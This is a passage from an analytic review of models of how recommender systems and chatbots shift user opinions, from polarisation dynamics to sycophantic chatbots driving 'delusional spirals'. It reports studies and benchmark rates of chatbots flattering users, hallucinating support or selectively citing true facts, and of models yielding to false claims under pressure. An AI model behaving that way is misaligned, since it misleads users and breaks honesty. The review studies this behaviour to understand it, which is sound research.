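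Rossi and colleagues combine the formulas for the click gain G and the distortion D, and ε drops out:

G = ½·(α/γ)·o₀·D + ½·((α + γ)/γ)·D²,

where D is negative if articles against lead. The curve depends only on the reader, so a designer who adjusts nothing but ε can choose a point on it but can't leave it. In the example, halving the distortion from 0.45 to 0.225 costs more than two thirds of the extra clicks.

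The size of the distortion also depends on the assumption that a headline influences the reader even if she doesn't click. Rossi and colleagues consider this assumption conservative, because a reader influenced only by the articles she clicks would end up with a stronger bias. That is true of the end points, which move to about 0.64 and −0.32 if skipped articles leave her opinion unchanged. But the baseline also moves, because she would now stay at 0.30 on average with random articles by clicking on the ones she agrees with. Measured from that baseline, the distortion is about 0.34 when articles in favour lead, which is less than before, and about 0.62 when articles against lead.

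### A taste that moves to whatever the system shows

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a user with no prejudice to pull her back. As in matrix factorisation, her taste is a vector p and each item a vector q, but here every vector has length 1. Her *affinity* for an item is pᵀq, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for indifference and −1 for complete dislike. After she sees an item, her taste becomes

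p(t) + η·(p(t)ᵀq)·q,

rescaled to length 1, where η > 0 measures how easily she is influenced. If she likes the item, her taste moves towards it. If she dislikes it, the affinity is negative and her taste moves away, towards the exact opposite −q. This is *biased assimilation*: people move towards content that they already like and away from content that they dislike. In Rossi and colleagues' model, by contrast, an article in favour always moves the reader in its own direction, however much she disagrees with it.

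Suppose the system shows the same item forever, and let θ be the angle between the item and the user's taste. The taste has a part of length cos θ along the item and a part of length sin θ at right angles to it. Each showing multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the second alone. Rescaling shortens both in the same proportion, so

tan θ(t) = (1 + η)^(−t)·tan θ(0).

Dean and Morgenstern state the result in terms of the squared affinity. Since 1/cos²θ − 1 = tan²θ, their version is

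1/(p(t)ᵀq)² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t)·(1/(p(0)ᵀq)² − 1).

The paper's proposition gives the exponent as −t, a misprint for the −2t in the proof. The misprint makes it seem that the user needs twice as many showings to move the same distance.

The table gives the angle for η = 0.1 and three starting tastes.

| Showings | Start at 60° | Start at 85° | Start at 95° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34° | 77° | 103° |
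| 20 | 14° | 60° | 120° |
| 40 | 2° | 14° | 166° |

A user who starts at 85° from the item is almost indifferent to it and moves slowly at first, but she ends up loving it, while one who starts at 95° ends up with the opposite taste. Exactly 90° is an unstable fixed point, and the hemispheres on either side of it are the two basins of attraction. The user's total drift is her initial angle to the item or to its opposite, whichever is smaller, so it is never more than 90°.

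The rule also implies that a system can't win someone over to an item she dislikes by showing it to her. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019), who introduced the rule in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* to study advertising and political campaigns, accept this consequence and argue that real persuasion often works through something that both sides already like. For example, a user who starts 120° from an item dislikes it. After the system shows her a second item, halfway between her and the first, 20 times with η = 0.1, she is about 74° from the first item and likes it slightly.

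Users may also become harder to influence over time. Dean and Morgenstern consider a step size that falls in proportion to 1/t, and the taste still moves all the way to the item. If the step size falls faster, the taste can stop before it reaches the item. For example, if η starts at 0.1 and halves with each showing, the user who starts at 60° stops at about 55°.

In Dean and Morgenstern's rule, indifference is unstable for every positive η, but biased assimilation doesn't always have this effect. An earlier model, in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization* (Dandekar, Goel and Lee, 2012), describes one person in a fixed environment, with an opinion between 0 and 1 and a bias of strength b. The model has an equilibrium between the two extremes. If b is above 1, this equilibrium is unstable, and she moves to 0 or 1 depending on which side of it she starts. If b is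 below 1, she moves towards it and stays there. Whether a user with biased assimilation moves to an extreme or settles in between can therefore depend on b, which Dean and Morgenstern's rule doesn't contain.

### Almost any item will do

Dean and Morgenstern measure a recommender's performance by its *regret*, the total affinity it has lost compared with a perfect match at every step:

R(T) = Σ (1 − p(t)ᵀq(t)), summed over the first T steps.

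In most learning problems, a system that settles on a poor option pays for it at every step, and its regret grows in proportion to time. Here the regret stays below a constant, because the user's taste moves to the item. For a fixed η, the constant is

tan²θ(0)·(1 + η)²/(η² + 2η).

(The proposition has a misprint here too, so the formula above follows the proof.) For the user who starts at 60° with η = 0.1, the formula gives about 17. The actual sum is about 4.5, however long the system runs. For an item that starts at 10°, the sum would be about 0.09. The better choice adds fewer than five units of affinity in total, so both items have the same long-run average rating.

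The system only has to determine whether the user initially likes the item. Dean and Morgenstern give a simple procedure for doing this from noisy ratings, given two items, one she likes and one she dislikes. The system shows one of them repeatedly and adds up the ratings. If the sum is negative, it switches to the other item for good. The number of trials and the expected regret both grow with the logarithm of the planned running time. The analysis has to account for how the trials themselves change the user.

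High ratings in this model are therefore weak evidence that the system found what the user originally wanted. For this reason, Dean and Morgenstern propose a second goal of keeping the user's tastes where they started, and a way to mix items to achieve it.

### Mode collapse and polarisation

If the system shows each user the item closest to her taste, everyone near a given item ends up with exactly the same taste. A thousand users and twenty items leave at most twenty tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this loss of local variety *mode collapse*. The overall variance of tastes can still rise, although they say it falls if there are fewer items than users. Suppose two groups of users have tastes 10° on either side of some direction, and the only two items lie 40° on either side of it. Each group moves to the item nearer to it, so the groups go from 20° apart to 80° apart and the overall variance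 rises.

In this literature, *polarisation* means that all tastes end up at two opposite poles. It doesn't require personalisation. Hązła and colleagues send everyone the same random messages, drawn evenly from all directions, and prove that any two people end up either in full agreement or exactly opposed. The proof tracks the angle between their opinions, which stays the same on average after each message. A quantity that stays within limits and has no average trend must eventually settle. The angle can settle only at 0° or 180°, because messages keep changing it by noticeable amounts anywhere in between. Since the average stays constant, two people who start 60° apart end up opposed with a probability of 60/180, or one third.

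The individual opinions never settle, because the two poles keep moving as new messages arrive. A person's distance from her starting opinion keeps changing even after her relation to everyone else is fixed. If each user instead gets a constant, personalised recommendation, each taste settles, and the population's final state depends on which items the system picked.

Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos (2021), in *Polarization in Geometric Opinion Dynamics*, prove strong polarisation for several variants of the model, meaning that opinions approach the two poles with probability 1 and stay close to them. Strong polarisation fails when every message comes from a fixed set of directions at right angles to one another, although a weaker form still holds.

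The case of two such directions also applies to a single user. Suppose a system shows her two unrelated items at random, with equal probability. Each showing of the first multiplies the ratio between the two parts of her taste by 1 + η, and each showing of the second divides it by 1 + η, so only the difference between the two counts matters. After 100 showings this difference is typically around 10. With η = 0.1, a user who started midway between the items is then about 21° from the one shown more often. Later the difference is usually larger and her taste closer to one of the items. But the counts are certain to become equal again, and her taste is then what it was at the start. It stays near one item or the other most of the time but never locks in. The average wait for the next tie is infinite, however, so an observer might easily mistake this for lock-in.

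All these results rest on the strong assumption that a message and its exact opposite have the same effect. Hązła and colleagues point to an experiment in which social media users who followed accounts with opposing views became more extreme. They also acknowledge research in which contact with opposing views reduced polarisation.

### Other people in the loop

A single-user model leaves out the people who influence the user and each other. If users average their friends' opinions, their friends' influence competes with the recommender's. *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (2026) proves for such a model that opinions reach a steady state, and that the more friends influence that state, the less recommended content does. Suppose that in Rossi and colleagues' example, friends get a weight of 0.15, taken from the weight on memory, and their average opinion stays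 at 0.30. The reader's upper end point then falls from 0.60 to 0.50, and the distortion from 0.45 to 0.30. But if the same recommender moves her friends just as far, their average opinion ends up equal to hers, and the end point is again 0.60.

Friends can also push the user away. Alidou, Baligács and Hązła (2025), in *Geometric opinion exchange polarizes in every dimension*, prove that when people influence one another by biased assimilation instead of averaging, they split into two opposite groups, however many topics there are.

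Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, place Rossi and colleagues' loop on a social network with several topics. Each user still has a prejudice, but the recommender now chooses a position of any strength for every user and topic. It does so to optimise a long-run score that rewards engagement and penalises extreme opinions, departures from the baseline and strong recommendations. For one user and one topic, their condition for a stable loop is

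E² < 4·W·R,

where E is the weight on engagement, W the combined weight on extreme opinions and departures from the baseline, and R the weight on strong recommendations. If W = R = 1, any engagement weight below 2 is safe.

The reason is that engagement in this model is the product of opinion and recommendation. Doubling both quadruples the reward and, once opinions are large, roughly quadruples the penalties. If the reward outweighs the penalties at one large size, it does so by even more at every larger size, and the recommender gains from making opinions ever more extreme. A prejudice can't prevent this, because opinions and recommendations here have no upper limit. In Rossi and colleagues' model, averaging combined with articles between −1 and +1 keeps the reader within bounds. The condition on the engagement weight is sufficient but not necessary, so a somewhat larger weight may still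 be harmless.

A longer version by Mariano and Frasca (2026), *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, adds a penalty for recommendations far from the user's current opinion. For one user and one topic, even a very large penalty raises the safe limit on E only from 2√(W·R) to W + R. The limit rises from 4 to 5 when W = 1 and R = 4, and doesn't change when W = R.

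The 2025 extension by Davidson and Ye links users through popularity instead of friendship. In their simulations, 500 users watch short videos for 1,000 steps. The recommender scores each video partly by how much the individual user has liked and watched it, and partly by its recent share of everyone's likes. A user watches a fraction w = 1/(1 + e^(−5·x·s)) of a video, where x is her opinion and s the video's position, and her opinion becomes

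x(t+1) = 0.9·[w·s + (1 − w)·x(t)] + 0.1·x(0).

Davidson and Ye's main change to Rossi and colleagues' model is the range of content. With the original two positions, they also found strong polarisation. With three to nine evenly spaced positions, opinions became more moderate, because one video usually went viral and drew everyone towards its position. The effect was strongest with an odd number of positions, which includes a neutral one. With eleven or more positions, the distribution of opinions hardly changed.

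Under the update rule, a user who starts at 0.6 settles at about 0.96 if she sees only videos at +1. If she sees only neutral videos, she watches half of each and settles at about 0.11. If the catalogue contains videos at 0.6 and the recommender shows her only those, she stays at 0.6. Much of the drift that Rossi and colleagues find therefore comes from a catalogue with nothing between the extremes.

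The weight the recommender gives to popularity determines which of these outcomes a user gets. With eleven positions, polarisation rose when popularity had less than half of the total weight and fell when it had more. A user's drift therefore depends partly on what other users like. She becomes more moderate only because the viral video happens to be moderate, and a viral video at an extreme position would pull her there instead.

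Davidson and Ye measure only how opinions are spread across the population, so a small change in their figures doesn't mean that individuals kept the same opinions. In *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics*, Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan (2023) explain that a recommender can change individual opinions drastically while their distribution across the population remains the same.

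## Can an agreeable adviser mislead a perfectly rational user?

A chatbot that validates whatever its user says can make her nearly certain of a falsehood, even if she applies Bayes' rule correctly. Chandra and colleagues show this with simulated conversations about one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulations they are safe, and the user starts out assigning that a 50% probability.

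Each round has the same four steps as the earlier vaccine example. The user voices a view in proportion to her current belief. The bot draws two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 3/5. It then replies sycophantically with probability π and impartially otherwise, and the user updates her belief based on the reply.

The sycophantic bot comes in two versions. A *hallucinating* bot may misreport a fact, so it always has a supporting reply available, while a *factual* bot can only choose which of the two true facts to mention. The user can be *naive*, taking every reply to be impartial, or *informed*, knowing the bot's strategy but not π, and estimating π along with the safety of vaccines. Chandra and colleagues simulated all four combinations for values of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value. They count a conversation as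 a *catastrophic delusional spiral* if the user's belief in the falsehood ever reaches 99%, even if it later falls.

### Twelve net confirmations

For the naive user, each reply multiplies or divides the odds of danger by 1.5, so only the difference between the number of replies for and against danger matters. If she starts at even odds, a lead of eleven replies for danger raises her belief in it to 98.9%, and a lead of twelve raises it to 99.2%. A conversation therefore spirals when replies for danger get twelve ahead.

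An impartial bot rarely causes a spiral, because 60% of its replies point to safety. Even in an endless conversation, the chance is only (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 0.8%. With a hallucinating sycophant, the rate of spirals is already significantly above this baseline at π = 0.1. It reaches 50% at π = 1, where the replies contain no information about vaccines and the user is equally likely to become certain of either answer. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion she voices first. But in the model she ends up certain of that opinion only about 74% of the time, because after one reply she is just 60% confident in it and may well voice the other view next.

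They also ran a control bot that hallucinates at random, whatever the user has said. It caused fewer spirals than the sycophantic bot at every π above 0. At π = 1, each of its replies is equally likely to point towards danger or away from it, and in about 23% of conversations the replies pointing towards danger outnumber the others by twelve at some point within 100 rounds. A chance run of such replies makes a sycophantic bot's next reply more likely to point towards danger too, but doesn't affect the control bot's next reply.

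### When near-certainty sustains itself

The paper reports how often users reach 99%, but not whether they stay there. Its parameters are enough to calculate this for the naive user. If p is her belief that vaccines are dangerous, the next reply points to danger with probability

π·p + 0.4·(1 − π) for the hallucinating bot, and

π·(0.16 + 0.48·p) + 0.4·(1 − π) for the factual bot.

If she voices doubt about vaccines, the factual bot can report danger when at least one of its two facts points to danger, which has a probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If she voices trust, it reports danger only when both facts do, which has a probability of 0.4² = 0.16.

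Her belief in the falsehood tends to rise when this probability is above one half. For a user who is practically certain of the falsehood, p is 1, and the two expressions become 0.4 + 0.6π for the hallucinating bot and 0.4 + 0.24π for the factual bot. They exceed one half when π is above 1/6 (about 0.17) and 5/12 (about 0.42), respectively. Each threshold is a bifurcation. Below it, replies on average pull even the most deluded user back towards the truth, and spirals happen only by chance. Above it, certainty in the falsehood sustains itself, as certainty in the truth does at every π.

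Above the threshold there is also a tipping point, the level of belief beyond which replies, on average, push her further towards the falsehood. The table gives this point for several values of π, along with the chance that a user who starts at 50% ever passes 99%. These chances are also calculated from the model and assume an endless conversation. Limiting the conversation to 100 rounds lowers them slightly, mainly at low π.

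| π | Tipping point, hallucinating bot | Ever passes 99% | Tipping point, factual bot | Ever passes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.8% | none | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 9% | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 31% | 92% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 44% | 76% | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 71% | 15% |

Just above the threshold, a misled user still has a good chance of recovering. With a factual bot at π = 0.5, a user who is 99% confident in the false claim has a 47% chance of eventually returning to the truth, compared with about 3 in 10,000 with a hallucinating bot at the same π.

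The results depend heavily on the user starting at even odds. With a hallucinating bot at π = 0.5, a user who starts with a 23% belief that vaccines are dangerous passes 99% about 4% of the time, while one who starts near 1% does so in about two conversations per million. The second user mostly voices trust in vaccines, and the bot agrees with her. Chandra and colleagues note that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rates without changing the pattern across conditions. But they introduce the model to explain how a slight suspicion grows into a firm conviction, and it does so only for questions that the user already considers fairly open.

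This limitation comes from the assumption that she voices each view in proportion to her belief. Someone who opens a chat because of a suspicion may keep raising it, however unlikely she thinks it is. If she voices it every time and π = 0.5, 70% of the replies support it, and her belief in it rises from 1% to 99% in about 58 rounds on average.

The model also makes the bot the user's only source of information. If she came across one true fact elsewhere in each round and gave it the same weight as a reply, the thresholds would double, to 0.33 and 0.83. With two such facts per round, the factual bot can't sustain the falsehood at any π. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), which models the loop in continuous time, also finds that strong enough outside evidence can reverse a trapped belief. A user can also bring outside evidence into the chat. When Shapira and colleagues gave language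 models conflicting claims, the models that changed their answer tended to side with the more trustworthy source over the user. In Chandra and colleagues' model, by contrast, a sycophantic reply depends only on the view the user has just voiced and the facts available.

### Why selected truths are enough

Limiting the bot to true facts lowers the rate of spirals for naive users, but the rate still rises with π and is significantly above the baseline from π = 0.1 upward. Spirals occur even with true facts because these users are mistaken about how the bot chooses which facts to tell them.

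The user treats a fact that points to danger as a random draw, which would be 1.5 times as likely if vaccines were dangerous as if they were safe. But a sycophantic bot that checks two facts for one that supports her doubt finds one with probability 0.84 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.64 if they are safe. The correct factor is therefore 0.84/0.64, or about 1.31, so she gives the bot's agreement too much weight. If the bot contradicts her, both facts must have pointed to safety. The correct factor in favor of safety is then 0.36/0.16 = 2.25, so she gives the bot's disagreement too little weight.

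Chandra and colleagues chose two facts per round for convenience, and this choice accounts for much of the protection that truthfulness appears to offer. With k facts, the factual bot's threshold is

π > 0.1/(0.6 − 0.6ᵏ).

It falls from 0.42 with two facts to 0.19 with five and 0.17 with ten, almost the same as for the hallucinating bot. Most contested questions offer far more than ten true facts to choose from, so a truthful sycophant may be nearly as misleading as one that makes things up.

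*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) allows any number of hypotheses instead of a single yes-or-no question. The user states one, again drawn from her belief, and the bot gives her an example of the kind it predicts. With Chandra and colleagues' numbers, such a bot would support the stated view 60% of the time. Batista and Griffiths prove that the average belief across users then stays the same, although each user becomes more certain of something. Someone who starts with a 69% belief in a falsehood therefore has a 69% chance of ending up certain of it, compared with 90% for the hallucinating bot at π = 1, which supports her every time.

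They tested the idea on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and how sure they were of it, and between rounds a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule. The share was 8.4% when the chatbot was prompted to confirm their guess with valid sequences, and 5.9% with the default chatbot, which had no instructions about which examples to choose. On a scale of 0 to 100, confidence fell by 57 points with random sequences and rose by 5 with the default chatbot. A typical participant probably guessed "even numbers going up by two" and then saw sequences such as 8-10-12, which fit both the guess and the true rule.

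### A user who expects agreement

The informed user knows that agreement may be flattery. Suppose she voices a doubt about vaccines to a hallucinating bot and initially considers every π equally likely. She expects the bot to agree with probability 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.7 if they are safe. Its agreement multiplies her odds of danger by only 1.14, which raises her belief from 50% to 53%, whereas a reply she knew to be impartial would raise it to 60%. A contradiction must be impartial, so she gives it full weight, and it takes about three agreeable replies to outweigh it.

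The simulated rate of spirals is accordingly much lower than for naive users. With the hallucinating bot, it is significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5 and declines once π reaches 0.6. She can detect a bot that agrees nearly every time, so she learns to ignore it and stays near 50%. Random hallucinations are harder to detect because they don't follow her opinions. When π is 0.8 or higher, the control bot is no longer less harmful to her than the sycophant.

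For informed users, the factual bot is more dangerous than the hallucinating one, the opposite of the order for naive users. The rate of spirals with the factual bot keeps rising with π and is above the baseline from π = 0.2. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces. A factual sycophant sometimes has to contradict the user, so its replies look more like those of an impartial bot. Its agreement is also still evidence, by a factor of 1.31 even at π = 1, so an informed user is right to give it some weight.

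Chandra and colleagues compare this with *Bayesian persuasion*, a theory by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent, even though she knows exactly how the investigation works. Unlike the prosecutor, the sycophant has no preferred verdict, since it supports whichever view the user has just voiced.

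However, the judge's beliefs are accurate on average, and the same principle limits how often an informed user can go wrong. When she becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she is wrong at most 1% of the time, as long as π and the truth about vaccines vary in the way she assumes. So if she starts out 50% sure, spirals occur in at most one in 99 conversations about safe vaccines, averaged over all values of π, though the rate for a particular π can be higher. Chandra and colleagues reply that even small increases matter, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But the rates depend on arbitrary settings, so they can't be used to predict how many people are affected.

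A perfectly rational user is therefore in serious danger only if she is wrong about her source. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) calls this error *selection neglect* and treats it as a form of irrationality. Chandra and colleagues call the naive user ideal, although only her calculations are flawless and her belief about where the evidence comes from is false.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides evidence on whether people make this error. In the study, 1,510 people made a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then discussed about two thirds of the decisions with a chatbot. On average, 62% of the considerations the chatbot raised supported their leaning. Yet people with opposite leanings made choices that were 0.22 standard deviations closer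 together than without a chat. With a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and this convergence disappeared, but choices were not significantly further apart than without a chat.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that users extract information from the replies, allow for the slant they are used to, and react to slant beyond that. This is evidence against describing most people as naive users. But the conversations lasted at most four minutes and each concerned a new decision, so the experiment doesn't test what happens after dozens of rounds on one belief.

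### How sycophantic are current chatbots?

Chandra and colleagues take π to be 50% to 70% as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The estimate comes from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which challenged the answers of ChatGPT-4o, Claude-Sonnet and Gemini-1.5-Pro to mathematical and medical questions and found sycophancy in 58.19% of cases. But that figure includes the 43.52% of cases in which the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. Changes from right to wrong made up only 14.7% of cases. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) leaves wrong-to-right changes out of its evaluation because they are not clearly errors.

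How often models give in also depends on details of the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that moving an instruction about the output format changes the rate, although the models it tested gave in at every strength of rebuttal.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models with simulated users, who each wrote five messages and adapted their pressure to the replies. The share of conversations with a sycophantic failure ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers drafted each scenario twice and preferred a version on which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight, had failed. *DelusionEval* (2026), which builds on transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, finds that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of such spirals.

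*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended the pressure to 25 turns, using a simulated user who never concedes and brings a new argument each time. The table shows how often four commercial models eventually asserted the user's false claim or stereotype.

| Model | False claim, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
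| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false claims include 2% to 8% of cases in which the model didn't give the correct answer even at the start.

π applies to a single reply, so it is not the same as any of these rates. If the chance of giving in were the same at every turn, 65% within 25 turns would mean about 4% per reply, and 97% would mean about 13%. But a reply can be sycophantic in the model's sense without giving in, by mentioning the fact that suits the user.

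Conlon and Schwardmann's count of considerations comes closer to this. If an impartial chatbot would raise equal numbers of points on both sides and a sycophantic reply contains only supporting ones, a share of 62% corresponds to a π of about 0.24. That is less than half the estimate in Chandra and colleagues' paper. It is above the thresholds for the hallucinating bot (0.17) and a factual bot with five facts (0.19), but below the threshold for a factual bot with two facts (0.42). The conversion is rough, because the points a chatbot raises also depend on the reasons the user gives. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of them raised more supporting than opposing points. About three quarters were less one-sided than the chatbots in the experiment, and there has been no significant trend since 2024.

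The assumption that π is constant is doubtful. Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94% of the failures came after the first reply, so sycophancy seems to grow as the user insists. In the model, a bot that starts mostly impartial would first move the user towards the truth, and its later agreement would often reinforce a correct belief. This would not help a user who keeps pressing the false view.

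### Is belief all that changes?

The work above treats the harm as a false belief. Nielsen and Osler (2026) argue in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that something more basic than belief may change. They distinguish *epistemic drift*, a person's loss of confidence in shared knowledge, from *existential drift*, a gradual change in what feels real and ordinary to her. Existential drift need not involve a delusion or amount to psychosis.

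Nielsen and Osler argue that other people keep us anchored in a common world because they have their own view of it and sometimes resist ours. A chatbot has no such view, but users may experience it as another person who shares their situation. Its constant affirmation can then make a private way of seeing things feel normal. The user may notice a growing tension with the world around her, or she may feel that she still shares a world with someone and notice nothing. Nielsen and Osler call both possibilities speculative. They expect little effect on most users, for whom the chatbot is one voice among many, and more on people who are isolated or already unwell.

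The model can't represent this kind of change, because its replies consist only of evidence about one question. In real conversations, much of the affirmation is about the user herself. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the cases also involve withdrawal from other people and excessive time with the chatbot, which their model doesn't cover.

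Withdrawal would also affect the model's predictions about belief. With one outside fact per round, the thresholds were 0.33 and 0.83. If the user stops seeking outside facts or gives them no weight, the thresholds fall back to 0.17 and 0.42, and a chatbot that was not sycophantic enough to sustain a false belief may become able to. A model could represent this by letting the weight of outside evidence decline as the conversation goes on. A change in what feels real would be harder to represent, and Nielsen and Osler propose no measure of it.

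## At what strength of agreement does a belief lock in, and can it be undone?

In *Sycophantic Chatbots*, a user's certainty can grow without limit because old evidence never fades. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, June 2026) instead models the user's doubt as counteracting the chatbot's agreement. A false belief then locks in only if the agreement is strong enough, and the user's confidence in it settles at a definite level.

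### Doubt against agreement

The user's state is H, the log odds she assigns to a false claim. If she gives the claim probability p, then H = ln(p/(1 − p)). H is 0 at even odds and about 4.6 when she is 99% confident in the claim.

Without a chatbot, she moves towards the falsehood at rate r₁ and towards the truth at rate r₂:

dp/dt = r₁(1 − p) − r₂p.

Left alone, her belief settles at r₁/(r₁ + r₂). A small change in p changes the log odds by that amount divided by p(1 − p), so

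dH/dt = r₁/p − r₂/(1 − p).

Since 1/p = 1 + e^(−H) and 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^H, the right-hand side is r₁ − r₂ + r₁e^(−H) − r₂e^H. The chatbot adds a push aH, which grows in proportion to how firmly she leans either way:

dH/dt = aH − r₂e^H + r₁e^(−H) − r₂ + r₁.

The loop gain a is the product of the *echo gain* (how strongly the chatbot mirrors the user's view) and the *flattery gain* (how much the user likes being agreed with), so there is no loop if either is zero.

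For a user with a low loop gain, doubt works more like forgetting than Bayesian updating. When she hears nothing new, her belief drifts back to r₁/(r₁ + r₂), however good her evidence was. The paper describes her as a rational Bayesian integrator, but a Bayesian would keep her belief until she heard something new.

### The threshold

Suppose r₁ and r₂ both equal r, so that she has no lean of her own. The equation becomes

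dH/dt = aH − r(e^H − e^(−H)).

Near even odds, the bracket is about 2H, so dH/dt is about (a − 2r)H. A small lean fades if a is below 2r. Above 2r, the lean grows until the doubt term, which increases exponentially with H, balances the agreement term, which increases linearly. The change at a = 2r is a *pitchfork bifurcation*, in which the fixed point at even odds becomes unstable and a stable one appears on each side of it.

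The table gives solutions of the model's equation for r = 0.5, where the threshold is a = 1. They are not measurements of anyone's belief.

| Loop gain a | Confidence at which the belief settles |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 50% |
| 1.5 | 84% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 94% |
| 10.8 | 99% |

Lock-in therefore begins well short of delusional certainty. At a gain of twice the threshold, the user still thinks there is a one in ten chance that she is wrong, and she becomes 99% certain only when the gain is almost eleven times the threshold.

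These confidence levels depend on the paper's assumption, made for convenience, that the chatbot's push grows in proportion to H without limit. If the push instead levelled off, as a·tanh(H) does, a gain of 3 would lead to 85% confidence instead of 94%, and a gain of 10.8 to 96% instead of 99%. The threshold would still be 1, which makes it a more robust prediction than the confidence levels.

### When the user leans one way

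Most users lean one way or the other on their own. For example, a user with r₁ = 0.4 and r₂ = 0.6 would settle at a 40% belief in the falsehood without a chatbot. The next table gives the solutions for this user.

| Loop gain a | Truthful state (belief in the falsehood) | Tipping point | False state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | none | none |
| 1 | 18% | none | none |
| 1.5 | 10% | none | none |
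| 2 | 7% | 61% | 84% |
| 3 | 4% | 55% | 92% |

At low gains, agreement only strengthens her correct view. The false state appears at a gain of about 1.68, together with an unstable fixed point that separates the two basins of attraction (a *saddle-node bifurcation*). Above that gain, the outcome depends on where she starts. At a gain of 2, a user who starts 55% convinced of the falsehood ends at 7%, and one who starts 65% convinced ends at 84%.

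The paper gives a > 2√(r₁r₂) as a necessary condition for two stable states. Here the threshold is only 0.98, well below the gain at which a false belief can sustain itself. When the false state first appears, the user holds the false belief with 72% confidence. Lowering the gain gradually reduces a misled user's confidence to 72%, after which it drops abruptly to the truthful state. The pattern is mirrored for a user with the opposite lean, so only the false state exists below a gain of 1.68.

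### How much evidence removes the false state?

The paper adds evidence as a further term, −k_s·μ, plus random noise. Here μ is how strongly the material points to the truth on average, and k_s is the weight the user gives to its source. The evidence removes the false state once it exceeds the largest net push that the loop can exert against her doubt. For a user with no lean, setting the derivative of that push to zero gives

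k_s·μ > a·arccosh(a/2r) − √(a² − 4r²).

With r = 0.5, the evidence needed is 0.33 at a gain of 1.5, 0.90 at a gain of 2 and 2.46 at a gain of 3. Doubling the gain from 1.5 to 3 multiplies it by more than seven.

At a gain of 2, evidence weaker than about 0.90 does little to correct the user's false belief. Evidence of strength 0.5 lowers her confidence in the falsehood from 90% to 87%, and evidence just below 0.90 lowers it only to nearly 80%. Slightly stronger evidence lowers it to about 8%, because the chatbot starts to echo the truth once she considers the falsehood less likely than not. If the evidence stops after that point, her confidence in the falsehood settles at 10%, but if it stops earlier, her confidence returns to 90%. Someone who judged the evidence by its early effect could easily give up too soon.

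Noise in the evidence can also free her by carrying her belief over the tipping point. With the noise settings that the paper uses in several of its plots (k_s = 0.5 and a noise strength of 0.5), a standard approximation for such escapes gives an average wait several hundred times longer at a gain of 2 than at 1.5. In this model, then, lock-in eventually ends, but its average duration rises very steeply with the gain.

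The evidence in the paper is material that the chatbot retrieves from the internet and cites, so the remedy depends on the same system that causes the problem, unless the user looks for evidence elsewhere.

### Selected truths add to the gain

A chatbot that picks true facts to suit the user makes the evidence depend on her belief. The paper represents this by μ = −b·H, where b measures how strongly the chatbot selects. The evidence term −k_s·μ then becomes +k_s·b·H, which has the same form as the chatbot's agreement, so the two simply add:

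dH/dt = (a + k_s·b)H − r₂e^H + r₁e^(−H) − r₂ + r₁.

With r = 0.5, a user with a gain of 0.8 does not lock in. If k_s = 0.5 and b = 1, selection raises her total gain to 1.3, and she ends up 78% sure of whichever view she leaned towards. Her trust in sources, which helped her when the evidence was honest, now harms her. Even a user immune to flattery (a = 0) locks in if k_s·b exceeds 1. Chandra and colleagues' informed user would discount facts from a chatbot she suspected of selecting them, but k_s is constant here, so this user does not.

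The rule μ = −b·H also assumes that the chatbot can always find stronger true support for a stronger belief. In practice, the supply of true facts limits how strong that support can get.

The paper concludes that fact-selecting chatbots are harder to counter than hallucinating ones, but this difference results partly from its parameter settings. In the plots comparing the two, the hallucinating chatbot has μ = 1, which under the paper's sign convention is a steady push towards the truth, while the fact-selecting chatbot provides no such push.

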